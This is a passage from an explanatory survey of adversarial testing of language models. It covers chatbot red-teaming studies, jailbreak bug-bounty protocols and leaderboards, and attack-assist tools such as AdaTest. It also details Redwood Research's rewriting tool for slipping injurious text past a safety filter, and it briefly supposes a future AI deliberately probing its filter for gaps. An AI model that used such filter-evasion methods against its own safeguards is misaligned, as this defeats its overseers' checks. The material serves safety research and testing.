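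As the analysts moved from blatant to subtle hate, their colleagues agreed less often on the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 and then 0.52. Subtle hostility rose from 15% of the hateful entries in round 2 to 29% in round 4, and it fooled the classifiers 46% of the time, compared with 18% for threats. As in Adversarial NLI, some of the later apparent failures were probably differences of opinion.

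### Conversations with bots

Xu and colleagues, also at Facebook, applied the procedure to chatbots. Their workers talked with a bot for 14 turns, keeping the conversation natural while trying to provoke an unacceptable reply. After each reply, they marked it as safe or unsafe and estimated how much of the population would object to it. Three other people then checked the labels. This check is more important than it is for a classifier, because the person attacking the bot was also the first to judge its replies.

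The workers held 5,784 conversations with ten versions of several bots, exchanging 78,874 messages. Nearly a quarter of the bots' replies were offensive, and four in five conversations contained at least one offensive reply. Workers mostly provoked the bots with hateful remarks about groups, personal insults and other offensive statements without swear words, or with probing questions on sensitive subjects. Bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of safe ones.

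An innocent question could make a chatbot fail. When asked if it had a least favourite country, one bot answered that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

The workers improved with practice. Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and found that the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation, which they attribute to workers discovering that bot's weak points. Workers also did better as they completed more conversations, and those who did well from the start were more likely to return. New instructions, which recommended open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing, led to more unsafe replies from the bots and fewer offensive messages from the workers.

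The researchers used the conversations to train a classifier that reads a message in context. On held-out conversations from the same collection, it scored an F1 of 80.8, compared with about 61 for similar classifiers trained only on the older datasets. It lost one or two points on the older tests. When they cut the training conversations down to single messages, the score was still 78.3, and they conclude that the adversarial collection matters more than the context. But the new examples also come from conversations with bots, unlike the older ones. The experiment had no ordinary bot conversations for comparison, so it can't show whether the improvement came from the adversarial collection or from training on bot conversations.

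They then placed the classifier around BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot at the time, without retraining the chatbot on the attacks. If the classifier flagged either the user's message or the bot's draft reply, the system changed the subject to a random safe topic. People judged each version's replies to 180 adversarial conversations. In separate, friendly conversations, the researchers counted how often the bot changed the subject, and asked other people whether they would rather have a long conversation with that version or with plain BlenderBot.

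| Version of BlenderBot | Safe replies to adversarial conversations | Subject changes in friendly chat | Preferred to plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.0% | – | – |
| With the 2019 dialogue classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% | 55% |
| With a newer classifier, older data | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| With the classifier trained on bot conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| With that classifier and a topic filter | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |
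| With the topic filter alone | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |

Most of the improvement over plain BlenderBot came from simply having a filter. The new data then reduced the unsafe replies from 23 to 10 out of 180. The system hardly ever interrupted a friendly conversation, and the preference for plain BlenderBot (53% to 47%) could have been due to chance. Only the topic filter, which steers away from subjects such as politics and religion, made the bot significantly less engaging, and only when used alone.

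The drop from 23 to 10 probably overstates how much better the new classifier is. A third of the test conversations came from workers who had attacked BlenderBot with one of the earlier classifiers in place, so the test included attacks chosen to beat those classifiers but none chosen to beat the new one. Xu and colleagues didn't run a second round in which workers tried to get past the retrained classifier, so the 94.4% measures only how it handles old attacks. A person who could adapt to it would presumably do better.

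They also tried to make the chatbot safe without a filter by training it to change the subject wherever an older classifier had flagged the training text. The best of three such versions gave safe replies to 78.3% of the adversarial conversations, about the same as BlenderBot with the 2019 classifier and well below the versions with newer safety classifiers.

Plain BlenderBot appeared much safer in ordinary conversation. An automatic classifier flagged 1.8% of its replies to friendly small talk, while human judges found 45% of its replies to the adversarial conversations unsafe. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) also tested the bots on 180 examples from the Wikipedia comments, which nobody had written to trick a bot. The filtered versions replied safely to about 98% of them, and the unprotected bots to between 54% and 68%. The comments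 come from a dataset of online abuse, so this test is also harsher than everyday chat.

### Testing current chatbots

Chatbots can now give detailed technical help, so testers look for dangerous instructions as well as offensive remarks in their replies. Testers often search for a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. A *universal* jailbreak works for many different harmful requests, so it is more serious than a single bad reply.

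The human tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) follow a protocol from Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Attackers get a list of eight harmful requests and access to a chatbot protected by classifiers. They have to find one strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight. This combines attacking classifiers with attacking chatbots, because an attacker has to get past the classifiers and also make the chatbot produce something useful.

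Dinan's workers collected points with no cash value, whereas these attackers could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign, with larger payments for succeeding on more of the eight requests. A language model grades the answers against a rubric, using replies from models without safeguards to establish how much detail to expect. This is much faster than asking three people to read every reply, but a detailed answer can still be wrong. Open access makes the attackers' effort harder to measure because some people join for reasons other than attacking the system. The researchers therefore count only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers.

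Experienced attackers now supply many of the jailbreaks used in research. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks. Most came from bug-bounty participants and from specialists at the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, and the rest came from academic papers.

Results vary widely between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse, a looser standard than detailed answers to all eight requests. The testers searched for combinations of techniques, either at random or with expert guidance. They found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding none is weaker evidence than finding some, because the result depends on how good the search was. Searches with expert guidance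 found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as random ones.

The leaderboard also compares two versions of Grok. With expert guidance, the testers found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

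## Choosing what help to give the attacker

Writers who see only the model's answers, as in Adversarial NLI, do nearly all the searching for the model's failures themselves. Software can do part of that search. The table lists four kinds of help, starting with the one that does the least.

| Help | What the software computes | What it needs | How it may narrow the finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or score | The model's output for each version of the text | Outputs | Writers keep refining one idea while its score is falling |
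| Highlighted words | How much each word affects the score | Gradients, or many extra runs | Writers swap words and keep the rest of the idea |
| Evidence | The known text or general rule behind an answer | The material the model draws on, or a simpler imitation of the model | Writers work through the weaknesses on display |
| Complete suggestions | New inputs from a text generator, often ranked by how badly the target model handles them | A generator and the target's outputs | Writers take over the generator's habits |

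Redwood Research's tool ranks replacements for a word the writer clicks, which puts it between highlighting and complete suggestions. The last column matters for training because a model trained on many similar failures may still make mistakes nobody looked for.

### Scores and highlighted words

Showing the score takes little extra work and is possible with any model that returns one, including commercial services that keep their models secret. The writer can see whether an edit helped, but not which word to change next.

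The direct way to find an influential word is to delete each word in turn and see how far the score falls. This needs only the model's outputs, but a 100-word text takes 100 extra runs. Developers with access to the model's internals can instead use the *gradient*, the slope of the score with respect to each number in the input. A single gradient calculation estimates the influence of every word.

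The estimate can mislead when the score has levelled off. If a text scores 0.99, a small change to any one word may hardly move the score, so every slope is close to zero even though deleting a word would still matter. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by measuring the slope at many points. The calculation starts from a *baseline*, an input that carries no information, and moves in a straight line to the actual text:

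$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *f* is the model's score, *x* is the actual input, *x′* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The attribution of an input is the score's average slope with respect to that input along the line, multiplied by how far the input has moved from its baseline value. The attributions add up to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives both the formula and this rule.

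Suppose that the story filter reacts to only two words, each of which counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent:

score = 0.1 + 0.2 × cut + 0.6 × cut × finger

An empty text scores 0.1 and "He cut his finger" scores 0.9. Along the path between them, the slope for "cut" is 0.2 + 0.6 × finger, which rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and averages 0.5. The slope for "finger" is 0.6 × cut, which rises from 0 to 0.6 and averages 0.3. The attributions are therefore 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to the 0.8 difference between the two scores.

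These numbers do not reliably predict how much the score will fall when a writer replaces a word. The 0.3 for "finger" suggests that replacing it would lower the score to 0.6, still above a threshold of 0.5. But if the filter does not react to "pinkie", then "He cut his pinkie" scores 0.3 and gets through. The two words count mostly in combination, and integrated gradients splits their joint effect between them. *Axiomatic Attribution* acknowledges that the method does not address interactions between inputs. A single gradient at the full text gives 0.8 and 0.6 here, exactly how much the score would fall if each word were deleted, so the simpler method is sometimes the better guide for an attacker.

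Dynabench offers integrated gradients through a button called "inspect model". According to Kiela and colleagues, the platform uses a software library called Captum to compute an attribution for each token. Since a word cannot be half present, the calculation uses the numbers that represent the text in one of the network's layers. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) derives the formula for such an intermediate layer. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that between 20 and 300 points bring the result within 5% of the true value. It also calls the choice of baseline an open question. A black picture is a common baseline for images, but text has no equally obvious equivalent.

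Experimental support for highlighting the words behind a prediction is mixed. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 crowd workers edited reviews to reduce a classifier's confidence in its prediction. Each treatment or control group had about 25 people, who made 7.5 edits per review on average and saw the model's prediction after each one. For a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word, workers clearly did better when they could see the weights. For BERT, only global explanations, which describe what a model responds to in general, had a definite effect. Highlighting is a local explanation, because it covers a single prediction. None of the explanations made people better at predicting what the model would answer. The workers were lowering a confidence score, which is easier than producing a confirmed failure.

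### What the trivia writers saw

In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues showed highlighting and evidence to people who write questions for Quizbowl, an American trivia competition. A moderator reads each question aloud, and players can interrupt to answer. Each question begins with obscure clues and ends with an easy one, so a model can do badly by answering late or wrongly.

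As the author typed, the interface showed the model's five best guesses and the point in the question where it first got the answer right. An evidence panel highlighted the words that mattered most. For a neural network, the software estimated each word's importance from a single gradient. The other target was a search system that looks for matching text in an index, and for it the software highlighted the words that had produced the matches. Authors could also read existing clues in the panel, which showed them what the model could draw on.

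In one worked example in the paper, the answer is Johannes Brahms. The author begins with a clue that names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model answers correctly almost at once. Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article, so the author calls him "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein" instead, and the model guesses Chopin. When the model later recognises the title "Variations on a Theme", the author gives it in German.

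In the logs of real edits, the highlights helped in some cases and failed in others. One author, writing about conic sections, saw "ellipse" and "parabola" highlighted, replaced that phrase with a formula for volume, and got the search system to answer "sphere". Another kept changing the highlighted words in a question for the neural network but gave up without fooling it. In interviews, several authors said it was most useful to learn which of their clues were stock ones. One had not realised that "Kraków becoming a free city" was a familiar clue for the Congress of Vienna.

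The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against the search system and 406 against the neural network. To check that the questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues mixed 60 of them with 60 from a national high-school championship and read them to experienced players. The players answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions correctly and 84.2% of the regular ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the adversarial questions earlier, with 41.6% of the question still unread, compared with 28.3% for the regular ones.

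The same questions were much harder for models. A third system, which no question writer had attacked, fell from 54.1% accuracy on regular questions to 32.4% on the first batch written against the search system. The leading Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on regular questions, but lost 300–30 to a comparable team on adversarial ones. In a second event, seven human teams of varying strength played over 400 questions written against the neural network and won every match.

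The choice of target affected what the question writers found. Questions written against the search system also fooled the neural networks, but those written against the neural network had little effect on the search system. In regular questions, 46% of the named people, places and works also occurred in training questions with the same answer. That fell to 35% in questions written against the search system, but only to 44% in those written against the network. Writers who attacked the search system, which depends on matching specific words, evidently learned to avoid familiar names.

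Even so, the failures they found were fairly varied. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% paraphrased a clue from the models' training data, 26% used a clue that wasn't in that data, and 25% required several steps of reasoning. A question could fall into more than one category. One question of the last kind described Abraham Lincoln by the building where Martin Luther King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech, and the model answered King.

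None of these figures measures how much the interface helped, because the study had no group that tried to fool the models without it. The regular questions came from writers who were not trying to fool the models. Motivated experts who saw only the model's guesses might have done as well. The paper also gives no writing times, so readers can't tell whether highlights made the work faster.

### Suggesting whole questions

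A generator gives the writer a first draft, as real review sentences did for some of Dynabench's sentiment writers. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) tested a "generative annotation assistant", which writes a new draft on request. The study included the control groups that were missing from Wallace and colleagues' study.

Crowd workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it, and marked each answer in the text. In the assisted conditions, a worker could mark an answer, press a button, and receive a question to accept, edit or reject. The assistant was BART, a Facebook language model that the researchers had trained to produce a question from a passage and an answer. They trained one version on SQuAD (a standard set of ordinary crowd-written questions), another on AdversarialQA (the questions from "Beat the AI"), and a third on both.

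The software wrote each question word by word, choosing at random among the most probable continuations. (Always searching for the most probable question gave drafts that were too alike.) It then put the candidates in one of three orders:

- by likelihood, with the question that the generator rated most probable first;
- by error, with the question on which the target model's answer overlapped least with the intended one first;
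- by uncertainty, with the question on which the target model was least confident first.

The second and third orders require the target's answers or confidence, but not its gradients. Some groups also received a suggested answer, so they could accept a complete example without writing anything.

Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned workers to one of twenty conditions and collected 2,000 validated examples in each. Three other people checked each question. Two conditions had no assistant. In the ordinary one, workers wrote questions; in the adversarial one, they also saw a strong question-answering model's answers and earned a bonus for each confirmed failure. Three more conditions added the assistant to ordinary writing, and fifteen added it to adversarial writing. The table shows a selection of the conditions, in which the assistant was trained on SQuAD for ordinary writing and on AdversarialQA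 for adversarial writing.

| Condition | Median seconds per question | Verified error rate | Seconds per verified failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% | 11,537 |
| Ordinary, questions by likelihood | 37.5 | 0.62% | 8,708 |
| Ordinary, questions by error | 55.6 | 4.02% | 1,760 |
| Adversarial writing, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 |
| Adversarial, questions by likelihood | 54.2 | 3.09% | 2,458 |
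| Adversarial, questions by error | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 |
| Adversarial, questions by likelihood, with answers | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 |
| Adversarial, questions by error, with answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 |

The paper's headline results are a speed-up of over 30% and a more than fivefold rise in the rate of fooling the model. Both figures are correct but come from different conditions. Assistance cut the time for ordinary writing by 34.4% (from 57.2 to 37.5 seconds) and for adversarial writing by 37.4% (from 61.5 to 38.5 seconds). The rate of fooling the model rose from 1.86% in unassisted adversarial writing to 9.53% with an assistant trained on both datasets, but workers in that condition took 56.3 seconds. The condition in the table's last row comes close to achieving both, with a time saving of 28% and a fooling rate just over five times the unassisted one.

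The speed-up in adversarial data collection depended on suggested answers. Without them, the largest time saving was 13%, and workers were slower than the unassisted group in six of the nine conditions. Questions chosen to fool the model are often strange, and workers need time to decide whether they make sense.

The time in the last column, which matters most for finding failures, fell from 81 minutes to 11, a factor of about seven. The starting point was unusually poor, though. Workers lost only the bonus if they submitted questions that the model answered correctly, so the 1.86% includes questions from people who had not tried very hard. Bartolo and colleagues attribute the low rate to a stronger target model and stricter checking than in earlier work.

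The ordinary writers in the third row saw no answers from the target and had no bonus for fooling it. They still produced more than twice as many failures per question as unassisted adversaries, because the software had put the questions that the model got wrong at the top of the list. The software's ranking did much of the searching, and the person decided whether a question was valid. None of the twenty conditions measured how often unedited suggestions would have succeeded, so the workers' contribution remains unknown. Workers asked the assistant for fewer than one suggestion per question on average (between 0.67 and 0.91).

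The researchers also trained a new model on each set of 2,000 questions and scored it from 0 to 100 by how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. On AdversarialQA questions that people had written to fool BERT, the model trained on the best assisted set scored 40.3, compared with 34.2 for the unassisted adversarial set. On those written to fool RoBERTa, the scores were 30.7 and 26.9. But all fifteen assisted adversarial sets did worse than the unassisted one on questions written against an older, weaker model, and also on MRQA, a group of twelve other question-answering datasets.

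This looks like the narrowing one would expect from a generator. The sets that did best on AdversarialQA came from assistants trained on AdversarialQA. With assistants trained only on SQuAD, the models scored between 27.7 and 31.1 on the BERT part, below the 34.2 reached with unassisted data. Some of the gain therefore probably came from the older adversarial questions, through the generator, and not from anything new the workers found. The losses elsewhere were easy to repair, however. After the researchers added 2,000 ordinary SQuAD questions to each set, the best assisted set came within half a point of the unassisted one on MRQA, scored slightly higher on the questions for the older model, and led by nine points on the BERT part.

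A higher fooling rate did not produce better training data either. The set in the last row of the table had the higher error rate, but the set in the row above it gave better results on four of the five tests.

### Proposing tests and judging them

BART made its suggestions without learning from the person using it. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool in which the user's choices influence the next batch of suggestions. Each test pairs an input with an expectation, for instance that a sentiment classifier should not call "I am a racial minority" negative.

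An AdaTest user starts with a handful of tests on one topic, which the target model may well pass. AdaTest puts seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, usually with the ones closest to failure last, where they most influence what GPT-3 writes. GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 new tests, the target processes all of them, and AdaTest sorts them by how badly the target failed. The user reads only the top few and keeps the valid ones, and AdaTest draws on the kept tests for the next prompt. AdaTest needs only the target's outputs, so it works on commercial services.

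Repeating the cycle produces tests that the model is more likely to fail. As one user accepted a series of negative remarks about food, the classifier's probability that a remark was positive rose from 0 for "This is not good" to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and eventually to 0.94 for a similar remark about eggs. A user has to check the tests because GPT-3 also proposes some with the wrong expected result, such as that "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative.

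In the first user study, ten people with a background in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early language model used here to complete sentences. They spent eight minutes on each task, using AdaTest for half the tasks and CheckList for the other half. CheckList is an earlier method in which testers write sentence templates for the software to fill in. Ribeiro and Lundberg gave CheckList live scores, as in AdaTest, and varied which tool came first. After removing invalid tests and near-duplicates, they counted about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. A user found fewer failures with AdaTest only once, by a single test.

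In the second study, 24 people with no technical training looked for inoffensive political statements that Perspective would flag as toxic. For each of two topics, they worked for five minutes with an interface like Dynabench's that updated Perspective's score at every keystroke, and then for ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Because AdaTest always came second, practice may explain some of the difference. Based on how much people improved with the simple interface between the first topic and the second, Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice explains a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold advantage.

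Participants also wrote statements on behalf of the political side they opposed. When people from that side judged whether they might post each statement, they accepted these only half as often as statements by their own members. Even when a generator supplies many sentences, the person judging them still needs to know the subject.

Suggestions can also broaden a search. A bilingual speaker looking for translations that assigned the wrong gender found 4 unaided and 32 with AdaTest. The unaided attempts combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and their jobs, whereas the failures found with AdaTest involved 30 subjects and 27 predicates. This was only one person, but it shows that unaided writers can search narrowly too.

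Ribeiro and Lundberg then trained models on the failures. The first round of training often overcorrected. One sentiment model had called neutral sentences about immigration negative, and after training on those sentences it also called "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral. To fix this, they ran AdaTest again on the corrected model, added the new failures to the training data, and repeated the process until failures became hard to find, which took about three or four rounds.

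They tried this on a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing, collecting about 42 tests on each of six topics. Training on these tests raised accuracy on PAWS, an outside dataset of difficult pairs, from 44.4% to 53.8%, while training on CheckList examples lowered it to 32.9%. Accuracy on ordinary data fell by less than a point with either method. Models trained only on the first round's failures tended to develop new faults, so repeating the process seems to matter as well as the source of the examples.

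### Giving the writer more control

AdaTest's suggestions resemble the tests the user has already accepted, which makes it hard to move to a new subject. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) addressed this with AdaTest++, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. They watched six researchers specialising in algorithmic harm and turned their methods into request templates, such as one for sentences in a given style about a given subject. Users can also write their own requests for tests, mark a result "not sure", and see a tree of the topics they have covered.

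Six practitioners from a technology company then used the tool for half an hour each. Three tested a commercial sentiment classifier, and the other three tested a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3, the same model that wrote the suggestions. They found about 0.8 failures per minute. Rastogi and colleagues compare this with 0.6 to 2 per minute in earlier studies of AdaTest and 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList, but those studies gave users a specific topic and some starting tests. There was no control group, so we can't tell from the rate whether the new features helped. Users also decided what counted as a failure, and some of their choices were debatable, such as counting the bot's opinion that Radiohead is probably the best band.

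The generator wrote about four-fifths of the failing tests for the classifier and nearly two-thirds of those for the bot. People began with their own ideas (one saw a child's mathematics book nearby and asked the bot arithmetic questions) and used more of the generator's suggestions over time. These suggestions did not lead everyone to the same failures, at least over half an hour. The six users created 27 topics of their own, only two of which overlapped, and the two people who created the most topics relied heavily on suggestions.

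A tool that generates examples on request makes it easy to collect support for a theory without testing it, and users sometimes narrowed their search in this way. One asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but not for comparable sentences without bias, which would have shown whether the word "Mormon" alone affected the classifier. Two others, convinced the bot could not do arithmetic, did not save the sums it got right.

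### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) is a controlled comparison in which people looked for failures in generative AI both with and without AI assistance. In the assisted condition, prompts from the AI generator succeeded on 19.1% of turns, compared with 12.9% for prompts people wrote themselves. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. People also chose when to use the generator and described it as most useful when they had no attack in mind, so the two kinds of prompt may have been used in different situations.

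The prompts people wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted condition than in the unassisted condition. One participant reported trying a few suggestions and then writing prompts in a similar style. Another valued the generator for helping them think through tactics systematically instead of guessing. Suggestions can therefore be useful even when nobody submits them, although copying their style could make people's own prompts more alike.

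*PersonaTeaming* (2026) had 11 industry practitioners rewrite prompts unaided for about ten minutes, then try suggestions from a list of attack categories, and then try a tool that builds suggestions around personas. Everyone worked in that order, so the design cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of practice.

In *Vipera* (2025), a study of a tool for testing image generators, most participants said the AI's suggestions were inspiring and saved them effort. Five thought the suggestions might become repetitive or uninteresting over time, which half-hour sessions can hardly test. Few valued the option to steer suggestions by choosing keywords, and two found manual steering demanding and wanted the software to anticipate their preferences. These responses fit poorly with the design of AdaTest++, whose designers added manual steering to counter the limited variety of automatic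 suggestions.

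## Building a rewriting tool: Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research built its tool for one narrow task. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and a filter must reject the fourth if it introduces an injury. Ziegler and colleagues call the three sentences the *prompt*, the fourth the *completion*, and all four together a *snippet*.

Redwood Research wanted a filter that would almost never fail. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a more powerful AI system might cause, where even one mistake could be too many. In a later retrospective, Redwood described the original aim as a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injurious completion. People can judge individual completions during training, but the researchers assumed that checking every sentence in use would be too slow or expensive.

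A filter that rejected everything would never let an injury through, so the stories also had to stay about as good as they were without the filter. Raters compared completions from the filtered and unfiltered systems and chose the better one. If they preferred each about half the time, filtering had not reduced quality.

Ziegler and colleagues call the choice of injuries arbitrary, but they wanted a simple task. Contractors with no special expertise can recognise an injury, and small models can do the task acceptably. This let the researchers push reliability to a level rarely studied in machine learning. On a harder task, ordinary mistakes would probably have hidden the rare ones.

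Some failures still came from the model's poor grasp of the situation, according to *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an essay by an outside writer who tried the tool. In one example, Jackie must press a button before a timer runs out, or a crate will crush her legs. The completion is "Unfortunately, the timer ran out."

### What counted as an injury

A completion counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury in the prompt was worse than the prompt had suggested. Illness and death also counted as injuries. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and have begun by the end of the completion, so "The dragon bit off his arm" qualified but "The dragon will bite off his arm tomorrow" did not.

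The stories were fan fiction, which has many doubtful cases, and the labellers' guide was eight pages long. According to *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, injuries to vampires, elves and werewolves counted, but injuries to skeletons, zombies and AIs did not.

The definition also covers injuries that the text only implies, which makes the task harder. In one snippet from the project, John tells Sara that if he wounds a man, he will text her about the weather. In the completion, Sara receives a text that begins, "Looks like we are going to have some snow tomorrow". The injury is clear from the prompt, but no word in the completion relates to harm.

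The software treated only a full stop as the end of a sentence, so a completion could continue past commas, semicolons and exclamation marks. This gave writers room to add distracting material.

### The generator and the filter

The completions came from GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns). The researchers trained it further on stories from fanfiction.net. They worked through the files in alphabetical order and stopped early, so its training data included a lot of stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy.

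The filter was DeBERTa, a model with 304 million parameters, much smaller than GPT-Neo. The system drew completions from GPT-Neo until one scored below the threshold or it had made 100 attempts. A completion could score low without continuing the text well. In one batch of completions for a scene about a nuclear bomb, the only one to pass was an author's note announcing a first attempt at fan fiction.

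To train the filter, the researchers needed many examples of injuries, but only about 2.4% of GPT-Neo's completions for randomly chosen prompts contained one. They therefore used hand-written rules to find promising stories. One rule matched stories with the word "sliced" near a weapon such as a sword and no food such as bread nearby. The researchers then replaced each story's last sentence with one from GPT-Neo and had contractors label the result "Yes", "No" or "Unsure".

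This produced 166,210 training snippets, 10% of them injurious. Because there were fewer injurious snippets, the researchers repeated them up to five times in training. They also counted "Unsure" labels as injurious, because they preferred a filter that rejected too much to one that rejected too little.

### From a blank page to rewriting

People could easily write snippets that fooled a filter trained only on these stories, so the researchers collected three more sets of training data, each from a different kind of attack.

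| Source of the snippets | Number for training | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Stories with GPT-Neo completions | 166,210 | 10% |
| Attacks written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases of those attacks | 12,514 | 21% |
| Attacks written with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

For the hand-written attacks, contractors wrote both the prompt and the completion on a web page that showed the filter's score. They could submit a snippet if its score was below 0.05 and they believed it described an injury. Other people then labelled the snippets and found an injury in fewer than half of them.

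The limit of 0.05 was a compromise, because injurious snippets with lower scores influence the filter more during training but take longer to write. The training penalty for an injurious snippet with score *f* is −ln *f*, so it rises from 0.7 at a score of 0.5 to 3.0 at 0.05 and 6.2 at 0.002.

Contractors found this work hard because they had to learn how the filter behaved, make the injury clear, and keep thinking of new ways to describe injuries. The researchers enlarged the collection by using GPT-3 to paraphrase the contractors' snippets. For the last set, they gave contractors an existing injurious snippet and software to help rewrite it, so contractors no longer had to write from scratch.

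The researchers let the writers submit completions that GPT-Neo would almost never produce, mainly because a future AI system might deliberately search for gaps in its filter. They wanted to find every gap, including those that current models would not exploit. Ruling out unlikely completions would also have been technically difficult and slowed the work.

### How the tool works

The tool shows the writer where a change might matter and which replacements would lower the score. To find the influential places, the software calculates the saliency of every token. Let *x* be the snippet, *f*(*x*) its score and *e<sub>i</sub>* the *embedding* of token *i*, which is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The saliency is the size of the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding:

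$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

The interface highlights in yellow the tokens with the highest saliency, calculated from a single gradient rather than with integrated gradients. This method measures only the size of the gradient, so the highlighting doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the score. The gradient also describes the effect of a tiny change to a token's embedding, and replacing a word is usually a much larger change.

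The list of replacements makes up for both weaknesses. When the writer clicks on a token, a second language model (deberta-v2-xlarge, a relative of the filter) treats that position as a blank and proposes words that would plausibly fill it. The software puts each proposed word *v* into the text, runs the filter again and calculates how far the score falls:

$$\text{drop}_i(v) = f(x) - f(x_{i \leftarrow v})$$

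It then lists the words in order, starting with the one that lowers the score most. The writer can also click between two tokens to get a list of words to insert. A screenshot of the tool shows a fight scene with a score of 0.68, and the list of replacements for "sword" begins with "katana".

With highlighting, neither the writer nor the computer has to try every position. Suppose a snippet has 80 tokens and the second model proposes 50 words for each. Testing them all would take 4,000 runs of the filter, but testing the words for one highlighted token takes 50.

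The whole procedure is a loop:

```
x = an injurious snippet from the ordinary stories
repeat until f(x) < 0.05 and x still describes an injury:
    highlight the tokens with the largest s_i
    writer chooses a token, or a gap between two tokens
    second model proposes plausible words for that position
    software ranks the words by f(x with the word in place)
    writer picks a word or edits the text by hand
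    writer repairs the meaning where necessary
writer submits x
other people label x
```

Ziegler and colleagues compare the process to hill-climbing, a search method that improves a solution through a series of small changes. Hill-climbing gets stuck when no single change helps, even if two changes together would. A person can get past such a point by rewriting a whole clause.

### Why a person has to check for the injury

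The score falls both when the filter misses an injury and when the injury disappears from the text. A filter that reacts only to the words "cut" and "finger" would give "He cut his pinkie" and "He cut his sandwich" the same low score, so "pinkie" and "sandwich" would tie for first place in the list of replacements for "finger". Only "He cut his pinkie" is a failure of the filter, and the ranking doesn't show this.

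*Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes a test of the tool on a sentence in which a friendly wizard makes a nuclear bomb "fizzle out of existence". The sentence scored 47.69%, and replacing "fizzle" with "shrink" lowered the score to 34.02%. Taking the first suggestion for every highlighted word lowered it to 2.62%. The resulting sentence, about a black glyph, a hologram and a laser sword, made no sense, but it described no injury, so the low score was correct.

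The writer got a better result by first thinking of a metaphor, describing the explosion as a flower of light opening its petals. This version scored 37.91%. The writer then changed smaller details with the help of the tool, which was good at finding words that raised the score. The plane became "the Chrysalis", its cargo became a "surprise" and the blast radius became a "damage radius". The score fell to 0.75%, just below the 0.8% threshold used at the time, and the text still more or less described a nuclear explosion.

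The language model that Ziegler and colleagues trained to write attacks had the same problem. They rewarded it for snippets that two filters, trained on somewhat different data, scored very differently. The researchers wanted injuries that a filter had missed, but in many of these snippets nobody was hurt and one filter had wrongly flagged an injury. The snippets also became too similar to one another.

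A writer's own judgement was not enough either, because after twenty minutes on a snippet the writer knows what it is supposed to mean. Separate contractors therefore labelled the finished rewrites without knowing where they came from. The rewrites went into the training data whether or not the contractors found an injury in them.

### One attack, step by step

A table in the paper's appendix follows one attack from 3:27 to 3:50 p.m. The target was a filter trained on the ordinary stories and the hand-written attacks. In the starting prompt, a man looks through binoculars at a pile of rubble where he thinks he has seen a survivor. In the completion, he says he had expected to "search over a hundred bodies in that building alone", which implies many deaths. The table shows only the stages the researchers found interesting, so it omits some edits.

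| Time | Examples of what changed | Kind of edit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
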